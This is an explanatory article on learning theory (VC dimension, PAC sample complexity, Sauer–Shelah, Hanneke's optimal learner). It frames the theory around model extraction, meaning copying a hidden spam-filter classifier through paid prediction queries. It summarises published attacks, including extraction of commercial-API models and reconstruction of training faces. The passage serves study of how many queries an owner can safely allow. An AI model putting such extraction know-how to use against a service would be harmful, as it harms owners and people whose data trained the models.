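# VC dimension, PAC sample complexity and what limited queries to a classifier can reveal

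## Querying a classifier you cannot see

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label an email as spam or legitimate, or a card payment as fraudulent or ordinary. Many companies keep such a program on their own servers and let clients send inputs and receive predictions, often for a small fee per query. Each answer reveals a little about the hidden classifier, and a client who collects enough answers can build a copy of it, which computer scientists call model extraction. How many answers are enough is a question for computational learning theory, which studies how many labelled examples a learner needs before it can predict labels it has not seen. The theory's central quantity is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which measures how rich a set of candidate classifiers is. An owner who wants to keep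 a classifier secret can try to use the theory to cap queries below the number a learner would need.

### A spam filter with 64 weights

Suppose a company sells access to a spam filter. Software first turns each email into a vector of 64 numbers, x = (x₁, …, x₆₄), called features (for instance, how much more or less often than usual each of 64 words occurs). The filter holds 64 weights, w = (w₁, …, w₆₄). It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products, and returns "spam" if the sum is zero or more and "legitimate" if the sum is negative. The weights define a flat boundary through the origin of a 64-dimensional space, and the client learns from the answer which side the email is on. Such a filter is called a linear classifier, or halfspace. Many linear classifiers also add a constant to the sum, which makes 65 numbers to learn, but this one does not. Multiplying all the weights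 by the same positive number changes no answer, so we can assume that w has length 1.

The company charges $0.0001 per query, so 10,000 answers cost a dollar. Both the price and the filter's 64 features have a precedent in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019), which describes an attack on a 64-feature linear classifier for handwritten digits and calculates its cost from Amazon's price at the time for a single online prediction. The filter is the target, and only its 64 weights are secret. The hypothesis class, i.e. the set to which the target is known or assumed to belong, is the set of all linear classifiers on 64 features.

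Owners have an obvious commercial reason to keep a classifier hidden. They pay for data, engineers and computing time before they collect any fees, and Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that the search for a good design often costs more than the final training run. A client with a copy can stop paying. Spam and fraud filters also depend on secrecy to be useful, because a spammer with a copy can test drafts on it until one passes, without sending the owner any queries.

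A copy of a classifier may also expose the original's training data. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, extracted a face-recognition model with 41,216 queries, then used the copy to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in the original's training set. Reconstructing the faces by querying the original directly would have taken about 800,000 queries. The model returned a probability for each person, which reveals more than a label alone. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes extraction as often a step towards other attacks rather than the attacker's final goal.

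The same work by Tramèr and colleagues named model extraction and demonstrated it on commercial services. Earlier researchers, notably Lowd and Meek, had described how to recover a linear classifier from its labels. The 2016 attacks targeted models on Amazon's and BigML's prediction services, which the researchers had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. On Amazon, copying a ten-class digit classifier with 64 features took 650 queries, 70 seconds and seven cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. On BigML, 1,150 queries were enough to recover a decision tree (a classifier that applies a branching series of tests) for credit risk. Both services returned a numerical confidence with each class, so the attacks needed far fewer queries than they would have with labels alone.

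### The extraction experiment

Judging whether a given number of queries is safe requires a definition of success. Chandrasekaran and colleagues define it through a game between a client and a server. The rules fix in advance a hypothesis class H, a way of measuring error, a tolerance ε and a maximum number of queries q. The game then runs as follows.

1. The server holds a target f from H. The client has a full description of H but does not know which member is the target.
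2. The client sends an input x of its choice, and the server returns f(x), the predicted class and nothing else.
3. The client goes on sending inputs, each chosen in the light of earlier answers if it likes, but never more than q in all.
4. The client puts forward a classifier h as its candidate copy.
5. The client wins if the error of h is at most ε, and loses otherwise.

A strategy is an extraction attack if, for every target in H, it wins with probability at least 1 − δ over the client's random choices. Here δ is the maximum allowed failure probability.

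The definition says "for every target" because otherwise a client that sends no queries and always outputs the same 64 weights would count as an attack, since it succeeds against one particular filter. If no method meets the definition with q queries, then each method fails on some filter in the class, but not necessarily on the company's own.

Assuming that the client knows H is reasonable in practice, because services often publish the type of model they use. Where Amazon's documentation omitted details, Tramèr and colleagues guessed them, tried an extraction and checked the result against the service's answers.

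A copy of a classifier can do very well under one distribution of inputs and badly under another. Error here means the probability Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] that the copy h and the target f disagree on an input x drawn from a stated distribution D. One of the decision trees that Tramèr and colleagues extracted classified spam. Their copy matched it on practically all inputs drawn uniformly from the space of possible feature values, but on only 87.2% of the emails in a test set. An owner who had measured error only on uniform inputs would have concluded that the classifier had been fully copied, even though the copy disagreed with it on about one real email in eight.

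For linear classifiers, Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead measure the distance between the two weight vectors. This distance is simple to convert to a rate of disagreement when all directions are equally likely under D. If the vectors have length 1 and the angle between them is θ radians, the distance between them is 2 sin(θ/2), and the two classifiers disagree on a fraction θ/π of inputs. A distance of 0.0001 thus means one disagreement in about 31,000 inputs.

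### What it means to learn a class

The game does not specify how the client should produce a good copy from the answers, or how many answers it needs. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) introduced the standard framework for such questions, now called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. The learner receives random examples, which are inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, each with the target's label. It does not choose the inputs itself.

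The definition has several quantifiers, and their order matters. In the form that Stefanus (2018), in *Foundations for Machine Learning*, takes from the standard textbook, a hypothesis class H is PAC learnable if there exist a learning algorithm and a function m(ε, δ) with the following property:

- for every ε and every δ between 0 and 1,
- for every distribution D over the inputs,
- and for every target f in H,

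if the algorithm receives at least m(ε, δ) random examples from D with labels from f, then with probability at least 1 − δ it returns a classifier h in H for which Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε.

The number m(ε, δ) may depend on the class and the two tolerances, but not on D or f, which the learner does not know. The same number must therefore suffice for every D and f. The smallest such function is the sample complexity of the class. For instance, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it is the number of labelled emails a learner needs to have at least a 95% chance of producing a copy that disagrees with the filter on at most 1% of emails.

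The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) explains that the two tolerances, δ and ε, allow for different problems with the sample. The tolerance δ allows for the chance that the examples are uninformative, in the extreme case the same email repeated. The tolerance ε allows for the fine detail of the distribution that even a representative sample will miss because it is finite. Success under every distribution is possible because the training examples and the test examples come from the same distribution, so kinds of email that almost never appear in the sample almost never count towards the error.

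Valiant's definition also required the learner to finish in reasonable time. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David treat the number of examples separately from the running time. This distinction matters here because a client may have enough answers to determine a copy of the classifier but no practical way to compute it.

The definition assumes that the target belongs to H, so some member of the learner's class labels every input as the target does. This is called the realizable case, and it is rare in practice. For example, two emails with identical features may be spam to one recipient and welcome to another, and then no function of the features labels both correctly. Agnostic PAC learning therefore defines D over pairs of inputs and labels and sets a weaker requirement. The learner must return a classifier whose error is at most ε above that of the best member of H.

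A client copying a classifier usually has an easier learning problem than the owner who trained it, because the classifier always gives the same email the same label, while recipients may disagree. If the client's hypothesis class contains the classifier, the client is in the realizable case. It is in the agnostic case if the class does not contain the classifier, as when the client fits a linear classifier to a decision tree, or if the server deliberately falsifies some answers. The best copy in the class may then be poor, and no number of queries will produce a better one unless the client widens the class.

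### Three ways to get an answer

Unlike a PAC learner, which is given its inputs, the client in the extraction experiment chooses its own. Its freedom to choose depends on the server and on what data the client owns, and there are three cases to distinguish.

A client restricted to random examples receives emails from the same stream as everyone else's and sees the filter's label for each. A client with a pool has unlabeled real emails and chooses which to send. Jagielski and colleagues gave their simulated attacker a pool of 1.3 million public photographs to use against an image classifier trained on a billion private images. In one version of the attack, it sent only a tenth of the pool. A client with full freedom constructs its own inputs and can submit 64 numbers that no email would produce. Learning theorists use the term "membership query" for a question about any input the learner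 chooses.

The PAC framework has let learners ask queries from the start. Valiant gave his learner two routines: EXAMPLES, which returned random positive instances of the concept to be learned, and ORACLE, which reported whether an input chosen by the learner was an instance. Constructed inputs were long awkward to use in practice because the oracle was usually a person, and people find it hard to label meaningless inputs. A prediction server can label them without difficulty. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore argue that constructed queries are the right model of an attacker, who has no reason to keep to the natural distribution and may not even know it.

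A client's freedom to construct inputs has limits. If the server accepts only whole emails and computes the features itself, a client that wants to query a particular vector must first find an email that produces it. And even a client that can construct any input needs real emails to imitate random examples.

Choosing its own queries can greatly reduce the number a client needs, because it can aim each one at whatever it is still unsure of. Lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan, Ozer and Yun (2026), in *Privacy*, define model stealing so that it must take far fewer queries than the number of examples needed to train a model from scratch. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on large language models, also distinguishes between kinds of access. It gives six attacks the same query budget but lets two of them construct their own queries, while fixed-pool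 attacks draw theirs from a shared set.

### What counts as a copy

Clients also differ in what they want from the copy. A rival firm that wants to filter its own mail needs accuracy, so the copy should correctly identify spam, ideally even where the target gets it wrong. A spammer wants the copy to agree with the target, mistakes included, because the spammer is looking for spam that the filter lets through. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) describes the first motive as theft and the second as reconnaissance, and calls agreement with the target "fidelity".

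Close agreement with the filter guarantees similar accuracy, but a classifier can be as accurate as the filter, or more so, without agreeing closely with it. Suppose that the filter misjudges 5% of emails. A copy that disagrees with it on 1% must misjudge between 4% and 6%. A perfect spam detector, however, disagrees with the filter on 5%, and a second filter that misjudges an entirely different 5% disagrees with it on 10%. Either may satisfy a rival who wants a working spam filter. The error ε in the extraction experiment measures agreement, so an attack can fail by that standard and still give the rival what it wanted.

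The most ambitious aim is to recover the parameters themselves. Angluin, who studied learning from queries in the years after Valiant's paper, defined a corresponding notion of exact identification, in which the learner gets one guess, which must be exactly right. For the spam filter, this would mean recovering the 64 weights up to a common scale. Even an ideal attacker cannot recover this much from a neural network. The common type is built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying a unit's constant and all its incoming weights by a positive number, then dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so no set of answers can distinguish the two versions. Jagielski and colleagues think the most an attacker can hope for from answers alone is a functionally equivalent copy, which matches the target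 on every possible input.

An owner cannot control what clients want and often cannot tell what kind of inputs they are sending, but can more easily control how many answers they get. NIST lists a limit on user queries among the mitigations for model extraction, but warns that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around it. The company with the spam filter would have to choose a limit. An honest mail provider might want 10,000 answers a day and pay a dollar for them, and a cap that turned such clients away would protect the filter but leave the company unable to sell it. The company needs to know whether any cap would give such a client enough answers to be worth paying for while giving every client too few to build a harmful copy.

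## What the VC dimension measures

The number of answers a client needs depends partly on how varied the candidate filters are. Vapnik and Chervonenkis, Soviet mathematicians who began this work in the 1960s, measured this variety by counting the different ways the members of a class can label a finite set of inputs. Counting the filters themselves does not help, because there are infinitely many ways to choose 64 weights, and two filters with slightly different weights may agree on every email that anyone ever sends.

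### Shattering

Suppose that every classifier in a hypothesis class H gives each input one of two labels, + or −. A set of m inputs then has 2ᵐ possible labellings. H shatters the set if, for each labelling, H contains a classifier that produces it. The VC dimension of H is the size d of the largest set that H shatters, or infinity if H shatters arbitrarily large sets.

To prove that the dimension is exactly d, we must find a single set of d inputs that H shatters and show that H shatters no set of d + 1 inputs. This also rules out larger sets, because a class that shatters a set also shatters all its subsets. Kearns and Vazirani, in their textbook chapter *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, remark that showing that no set of d + 1 inputs is shattered is usually much harder, since it concerns every set of that size. For the lower bound, one shattered set is enough, even if H fails to shatter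 others of the same size. For example, if the classifiers are straight lines anywhere in the plane, they cannot shatter three points in a row, because no line separates the middle point from the outer two. But they can give the three corners of a triangle all eight labellings, so the dimension is at least 3.

### Five classes and their dimensions

A threshold classifier labels a number x as + if x ≥ a, and as − otherwise. The input 0 gets + when a = −1 and − when a = 1, so the class of threshold classifiers shatters a set of one input. No threshold labels the smaller of two inputs + and the larger −, so the class shatters no set of two, and its VC dimension is 1.

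An interval classifier labels x as + if x lies between two endpoints. An interval can contain both of two given numbers, either one alone, or neither. With three numbers, an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, so it can't label only the outer two +, and the VC dimension is 2. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) extends the argument to unions of up to s intervals, which have dimension 2s. The dimension is no higher because labelling 2s + 1 numbers alternately, starting and ending with +, would take s + 1 intervals.

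The spam filter belongs to the class of halfspaces through the origin, which has VC dimension n when there are n features. The first half of the proof uses the inputs e₁, …, eₙ, where eᵢ has a 1 in feature i and 0 everywhere else. The filter's sum on eᵢ is the weight wᵢ, so we can produce any labelling of these inputs by setting each weight to 1 or −1.

For the second half, we show that the class shatters no set of n + 1 inputs. There are more vectors than dimensions, so some combination α₁x₁ + … + αₙ₊₁xₙ₊₁ equals zero although the αᵢ are not all zero. We can assume that at least one αᵢ is negative, since otherwise we can reverse all the signs. If a filter w labelled xᵢ legitimate where αᵢ is negative and spam everywhere else, each product αᵢ(w·xᵢ) would be zero or more, and strictly positive where αᵢ is negative, so the products would add up to a positive number. But they add up to w·0,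 which is zero, so no filter produces this labelling.

This is close to the proof in Sutherland's lecture notes, *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (2025), which covers inputs exactly on the boundary. Sutherland points out that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook misses that case. The notes also cover filters that add a constant to the sum. The constant acts as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1, so the dimension rises to n + 1. The company's filter therefore comes from a class of dimension 64, which would be 65 with a constant.

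A parity classifier takes n bits as input and labels them by whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of the n positions is odd or even. If the input has a single 1, in position i, the label shows whether i belongs to the subset. The n inputs of this kind can therefore take any labelling, so the VC dimension is at least n. It is also at most n, because shattering n + 1 inputs would take 2ⁿ⁺¹ classifiers and there are only 2ⁿ, one for each subset.

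The last class has a single parameter and infinite VC dimension. Its classifiers label a number x by the sign of sin(ωx), where ω is the hidden frequency. The online tutorial *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* proves this with the inputs xⱼ = 2π·10⁻ʲ, for j from 1 to any m. The frequency ω = ½(1 + Σ 10ⁱ) produces any given labelling, where the sum runs over the inputs xᵢ that should get −. Then ωxⱼ = π(10⁻ʲ + Σ 10ⁱ⁻ʲ), with the sum over the same i. Terms with i > j are even numbers, so they add whole turns and leave the sine unchanged. The term with i = j is present only if xⱼ should get −, and it adds half a turn, which makes the sine negative. The remaining terms add a positive angle of less than π/4, which is too small to change the sign. For the labels −, +, − on three inputs, ω = ½(1 + 10 + 1000) = 505.5. After whole turns are removed, the angles are 1.1π, 0.11π and 1.011π,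 whose sines have the required signs.

### Counting the possible labellings

If a set has more than d inputs, at least one labelling is impossible. As the set grows, almost all of them become impossible. According to the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of dimension d can label m inputs in at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

ways, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to pick i of the m inputs. For m ≥ d, this sum is at most (em/d)ᵈ, with e ≈ 2.718. The number of labellings can double with each new input until m reaches d, but from then on it grows only like a power of m. For intervals and three inputs, the sum is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, which is every labelling except +, −, +.

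Sutherland derives the lemma from a stronger statement by Alain Pajor: the number of labellings a class produces on a finite set S is at most the number of subsets of S it shatters. The empty set counts as shattered, so the statement holds if there is only one labelling. If there are more, some input x in S gets + from some classifiers and − from others. We split the class into two parts by the label given to x. Each part produces fewer labellings than the whole class, so we can assume by induction that it shatters at least as many subsets as it produces labellings. None of these subsets contains x, because all the classifiers in a part agree on x. If both parts shatter the same subset T, we have counted T twice, but the whole class then shatters both T and T together with x, which makes up for the double count. This proves Pajor's statement, and the lemma follows because a class of dimension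 d shatters only subsets with at most d members, and the sum above is the number of such subsets.

For the spam filter, d is 64. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 10,000 emails, but filters with 64 weights can produce fewer than 2⁵⁵⁹ of them. A client that pays a dollar for the labels of 10,000 emails, all chosen in advance, therefore gets less than 559 bits of information about the filter, or about an eighteenth of a bit per answer. The same restriction makes learning possible, because the labels the client has already seen rule out most labellings of the remaining emails.

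### Parameters, class size and single classifiers

The VC dimension can differ from the number of parameters, though the two are easy to confuse because they agree for halfspaces. Even for halfspaces, the agreement depends on how we write the weights. If we fix the length of the weight vector at 1, only 63 of the 64 weights are free, but the dimension is still 64. If the company stored each weight as the sum of two numbers, it would have 128 parameters, but the class and its dimension would stay the same. The sine family has one parameter and infinite dimension because ω can have as many digits as there are labels to store. A computer that keeps ω in 64 bits can represent at most 2⁶⁴ frequencies, so the dimension is then at most 64.

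That last step works for any finite class. Shattering d inputs takes at least 2ᵈ classifiers, so the VC dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of classifiers. The dimension equals the logarithm for parities, but the logarithm can be much larger. Blumer and colleagues give the example of linear classifiers, with a constant term, on n yes-or-no features. For n = 64 there are at least 2²⁰¹⁶ different classifiers, so specifying one can take 2,016 bits or more, but the VC dimension is at most 65.

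The VC dimension is also a property of a class, not of any one classifier. The class containing only the company's filter has dimension 0, but the filter also belongs to the class of linear classifiers, which has dimension 64, and to the class of all functions of an email, which has infinite dimension. The relevant class depends on what the client already knows. Even a class of infinite dimension may contain simple targets that are easy to learn.

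Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, study the "split VC dimension", which adapts the VC dimension to a single function whose input is a sequence. For any division of the sequence's positions into two groups, each way of filling the first group turns the function into a classifier of the second group's contents, and these classifiers form a class with its own VC dimension. The split VC dimension is the largest value that any division gives. It can be high even for a function whose rule is known. For example, a function that receives a string of bits and a position, and returns the bit at that position, has a split VC dimension that grows at least in proportion to the length of the string. A high value is therefore not evidence that a classifier is hard to copy.

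### Neural networks

For neural networks, the known bounds depend on the number of weights W (including constants), the number of layers L, and the kind of unit. The simplest unit is a threshold unit, which is a linear classifier. Kearns and Vazirani use the Sauer–Shelah lemma to bound the dimension of a layered network of s ≥ 2 such units, each with r inputs. Each unit comes from a class of dimension r + 1, so it can label m inputs in at most (em/(r + 1))ʳ⁺¹ ways, and the whole network can label them in at most that number raised to the power s. Shattering the m inputs requires 2ᵐ labellings, and comparing the two numbers shows that the dimension is at most 2(r + 1)s log₂(es). A network with 64 features, 64 hidden units and one output unit has 4,225 weights and constants, and the bound is about 63,000.

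The table gives bounds for larger families, up to constant factors. The first three rows come from *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017), which proves the ReLU bounds and collects earlier results. The last two rows are for transformers, the architecture behind large language models, in which each position of the input draws information from others through a mechanism called attention. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) analyses "hard" attention, which uses only the positions with the highest score. Dooley and colleagues analyse the usual "softmax" attention, which blends all positions. T is the length of the input.

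| Network | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold units | W log W | W log W |
| ReLU units | WL log(W/L) | WL log W |
| Piecewise polynomial units | WL log(W/L) | WL² + WL log W |
| Transformer, hard attention | WL log(TW/L) | WL log(TW) |
| Transformer, softmax attention, fixed size | T | T⁴ |

The lower bounds hold for the richest architectures of a given size, not for all of them. In the last row, the constants depend on the particular transformer, and the gap is so wide that an owner learns little from the result except that the dimension is finite.

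Depth raises the VC dimension of ReLU networks for much the same reason that one frequency was enough for the sine family. Bartlett and colleagues build a network that stores labels as the binary digits of its weights. The first layer selects a weight and later layers read its digits in blocks, so a deeper network can retrieve more labels from each weight. The proof relies on weights of unlimited precision. With W = 1 million weights and L = 20 layers, WL log₂ W is about 400 million, ignoring an unknown constant factor. But if each weight has 32 bits, there are at most 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different networks, so the VC dimension cannot exceed 32 million.

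### More than two labels, and scores

Many services choose between more than two labels, for which the nearest counterpart of the VC dimension is the Natarajan dimension. *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2025) defines it through two labellings of the same set of inputs, f and g, that differ on every input. The hypothesis class must contain a classifier for every way of following f on some of the inputs and g on the others. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest set for which such an f and g exist. With two labels it equals the VC dimension, and for any fixed number of labels a class is learnable exactly when its Natarajan dimension is finite. If the number of labels is unlimited, some classes of Natarajan dimension 1 are not learnable. The DS dimension then determines which classes are learnable, though Cohen and colleagues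 show that the Natarajan dimension still controls how many examples an agnostic learner needs when ε is small.

The pseudo-dimension is the counterpart of the VC dimension for functions that return a score. It is the largest m for which there are m inputs, each with its own cut-off, such that functions in the class can produce all 2ᵐ patterns of scores above and not above the cut-offs. For a neural network of fixed architecture, it equals the VC dimension of the classifier obtained by keeping only the sign of the score. This means the two classes are equally rich, but not that a score reveals only as much as its sign.

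### Shattering as secrecy

Suppose that H shatters a set of d inputs. The owner tosses a fair coin to label each one, then picks a classifier from H that matches the results as the target. Such a classifier exists because H shatters the set. A client that learns the labels of k of these inputs learns nothing about the other d − k. All 2ᵈ⁻ᵏ labellings of the rest are still equally likely, and exactly half give any unseen input a +. As long as the client queries only inputs in the set, neither computing power nor a clever choice of inputs helps it predict the remaining labels.

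Blumer and colleagues used this argument to show that the number of random examples a learner needs must grow with d. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues later sharpened this bound in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*. For the spam filter, each of the inputs e₁, …, e₆₄ is an email in which only one of the 64 words occurs unusually often, and its label gives the sign of that word's weight. If the company had chosen the signs by tossing coins, a client with 63 of the labels could only guess the last. A client with 32 labels would get half of the other 32 wrong on average, an error of 25% if the 64 emails are equally likely.

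This protection applies only within the shattered set. Thresholds shatter the set {0}, but a client that sends −1 and gets + knows that 0 is + too. An email with twice as much of the first word as e₁ has the same label as e₁, so the client can learn e₁'s label by sending that email instead. For more than 64 emails, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits how many labellings are possible. Even on the shattered set, the client can buy all 64 labels for less than a cent at the company's price. It would then know the sign of each weight but not its size, so it still would not have a full copy of the classifier.

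The argument also depends on the coin tosses. Any 64 linearly independent emails form a shattered set, even if two of them are almost identical. Some filters in the class call one of the two spam and the other legitimate, but the boundary of such a filter has to pass through the narrow gap between them. Most filters give both emails the same label, so a client that has seen one label can sensibly guess the same for the other. Shattering guarantees only that, for any strategy that leaves part of the set unseen, some filter in the class defeats it, and a filter trained on real mail may not be that filter.

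## How many random examples a learner needs

A client that chooses its own inputs can learn the labels of 64 shattered emails with 64 queries, but one that receives random examples has to wait for each email to turn up, and some may be rare. Until a rare email arrives, the client can only guess its label. The classical lower bound on sample complexity combines this wait with the coin-toss argument for shattered sets.

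### A lower bound from rare emails

Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved that if a class has VC dimension d ≥ 2, and if ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100, then every learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) random examples. The bound holds even for learners that have unlimited computing power and can return a classifier from outside the class.

The proof uses d inputs that the class shatters. One is common, with probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d − 1 are rare and share the remaining 8ε equally. For the spam filter with ε = 0.01, these inputs can be the emails e₁, …, e₆₄, where e₁ makes up 92% of the mail and each of the other 63 is about one email in 790. Every candidate target labels the common email as spam, and a coin toss decides the label of each rare one. As before, the class contains a filter for every result of the tosses.

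Suppose a sample contains at most half of the rare emails. Then at least (d − 1)/2 of them are missing, and any classifier the learner returns is wrong on each missing one with probability 1/2. On average, it is wrong on at least (d − 1)/4 of the rare emails. Each rare email has probability 8ε/(d − 1), so the average error is at least 2ε.

This is an average over targets, and we need a single target on which the learner often fails. At least one target must give an average error of 2ε or more over the samples that miss half of the rare emails. All the candidates agree on the common email, so we can assume the learner labels it correctly, and the learner's error therefore never exceeds 8ε. If p is the probability, over these samples, that the error is above ε, the average is at most 8εp + ε(1 − p), which reaches 2ε only if p is at least 1/7.

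We still need to check that such samples are likely enough. Among m = (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, the expected number of rare emails is 8εm = (d − 1)/4. To see more than half of the different rare emails, the client would have to draw at least twice this expected number. By the Chernoff bound, which limits how far a count of independent events strays from its mean, the probability of this is at most e^(−(d − 1)/12). For d ≥ 2 that is at most about 0.92, so at least 7.99% of samples miss half or more of the rare emails. The learner fails on at least a seventh of these, or 1.14% of all samples, which is more than δ allows.

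The condition on ε is needed because the total probability of the rare emails cannot exceed 1, and the condition on δ comes from the 1.14%. For larger d, the learner fails much more often than the theorem requires. When d = 64, nearly every sample of 196 examples misses half of the rare emails, and the learner fails about one time in seven.

### The price of confidence

A learner needs more examples to reduce its failure probability δ, although the formula (d − 1)/(32ε) does not contain δ. Blumer and colleagues proved this with two classifiers that agree on one input, a, and disagree on another, b. Let b have probability ε and a the rest. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, all m examples are copies of a, and the learner cannot tell which classifier is the target. Whatever label it then gives b is wrong for one of the two, producing an error of ε, or slightly more if b is made slightly more likely.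 To keep the probability of such a sample below δ, the learner needs at least ((1 − ε)/ε)·ln(1/δ) examples.

The argument works for ε < 1/2 and for any class that contains two such classifiers. It fails for a class of two classifiers that always disagree, because a single example identifies the target. For every other class with at least two members, both lower bounds apply, so a learner needs at least on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

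For the spam filter, with d = 64 and ε = δ = 0.01, the rare-email bound is 63/0.32, or 197 examples, and the confidence bound is 99 × ln 100, or 456. The confidence bound doesn't depend on the number of weights, so it would be the same for a class of only two filters. With these constants, the rare-email bound becomes the larger of the two only when the VC dimension d reaches 147.

The constants are weak, however, and Ehrenfeucht and colleagues did not seriously try to improve them. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) raised the coefficient by a factor of 8/3, which increases the minimum from 197 examples to 525. For the spam filter, we can get a stronger result from the same 64 emails by replacing the Chernoff bound with an exact calculation. A sample of m examples misses a given rare email with probability (1 − 0.08/63)ᵐ, so the average error is at least 4% × (1 − 0.08/63)ᵐ. For 196 examples this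 is 3.1%, about three times the client's target. If a learner's error is never above 8%, and is above 1% at most one time in a hundred, its average error is at most 0.01 × 8% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.07%. The lower bound on the average error stays above 1.07% up to 1,037 examples, so the client needs at least 1,038.

### Any filter that fits the data

The simplest strategy for a learner is to return any member of the class that agrees with every label in the sample. For linear classifiers, linear programming can find one.

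The strategy is easiest to analyse when the class H is finite. Call a filter in H bad if its error is above ε. A bad filter agrees with the target on one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and on m of them with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that at least one bad filter fits the sample is therefore below |H|·e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of filters in H. This bound is at most δ when m is at least (1/ε)·ln(|H|/δ).

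If the company stores each of the 64 weights in 32 bits, there are at most 2²⁰⁴⁸ filters, and the formula gives about 142,000 examples. This bound applies only if the client knows the format and returns a filter that uses it. The bound grows with the number of bits per weight, though extra bits make little difference to how the filter labels mail.

For an infinite class we cannot add up the chances filter by filter. Vapnik and Chervonenkis got around this by imagining a second sample, also of m examples. If a filter with error above ε fits the real sample, it will probably make at least εm/2 mistakes on the imaginary one. We then need to consider only how filters label these 2m inputs, and by the Sauer–Shelah lemma there are at most (2em/d)ᵈ ways. Now fix the 2m inputs and decide at random which half is the real sample. For any one labelling with at least εm/2 mistakes, the chance that all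 the mistakes fall in the imaginary half is at most 2^(−εm/2). The probability that some bad filter fits the real sample is thus at most

2 · (2em/d)ᵈ · 2^(−εm/2).

The middle factor grows like a power of m and the last factor shrinks exponentially, so the product eventually falls below δ. Blumer and colleagues used this to show that any learner that returns a consistent member of the class succeeds if the sample size is at least the larger of (4/ε)·log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε)·log₂(13/ε).

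For the spam filter, the two expressions come to about 3,100 and 530,000, so 530,000 examples are enough. Much of that figure comes from rounding to get a tidy formula. The smallest m for which the product above is at most 0.01 is about 180,000.

### How voting removed the logarithm

The upper bound has a factor of log(1/ε) that the lower bound lacks. In 1989 Ehrenfeucht and colleagues left open whether some learner could always avoid this factor.

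A learner that merely fits the data sometimes cannot avoid a factor of ln(1/ε) in the number of examples it needs. Suppose there are N = d/(2ε) equally likely inputs, and the class contains every classifier that labels at most d of them −, so its VC dimension is d. Let the target label everything +. If at least d inputs are unseen, the learner may label d of them −, which fits the data perfectly but gives an error of 2ε. To guarantee an error of at most ε, the sample must leave at most d/2 inputs unseen. That takes about N·ln(2N/d) = (d/2ε)·ln(1/ε) examples, because random draws increasingly repeat inputs already seen.

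In this example a learner could avoid the trouble by labelling unseen inputs +. But *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier results showing that for some classes, every learner that must return a member of the class needs more examples than the lower bound. An optimal learner must therefore be free to return something else, such as a majority vote of several members.

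Voting works because classifiers trained on different data tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a classifier g errs with probability p, and another classifier h fits n fresh examples. About pn of these examples lie in the region where g errs, and h labels all of them correctly. By the classical bound applied inside that region alone, the error of h there is at most of order (d/(pn))·log(pn/d). The probability that both err on the same input is p times this error, so it is at most of order (d/n)·log(pn/d). When p is a constant multiple of d/n, the logarithm is a constant.

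Hans Simon used this argument in 2015 to reduce the logarithm to a function that grows extremely slowly. Shortly afterwards Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed it altogether. His algorithm splits the sample into four parts and calls itself three times on one of them. Each call also trains on two of the remaining three parts, and each leaves out a different one. Classifiers from one call are therefore independent of a part that all the classifiers from the other two calls fit, as the argument requires. The final vote can be wrong only where the majority from one call errs together with many classifiers from the others, and Hanneke showed by induction that this is rare enough. The sample complexity in the realizable case is thus of order

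(d + log(1/δ))/ε,

which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

Hanneke's scheme trains about m^0.79 classifiers on a sample of size m, or roughly 9,200 when m is 100,000. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that bagging, a simpler and standard method from 1996, does as well. Bagging draws each training set at random from the sample, with repetition allowed, trains a classifier on each set, and takes a vote. By Larsen's theorem, 303 classifiers are enough for the same sample size and δ = 0.01.

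Aden-Ali and colleagues then split the sample into three equal parts, trained one consistent classifier on each, and showed that the majority vote of the three has an expected error of order d/n, the best possible. They conjectured that this method is also optimal when the learner must succeed with probability 1 − δ. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) gave a short proof of the conjecture in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*.

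### From a rate to a number

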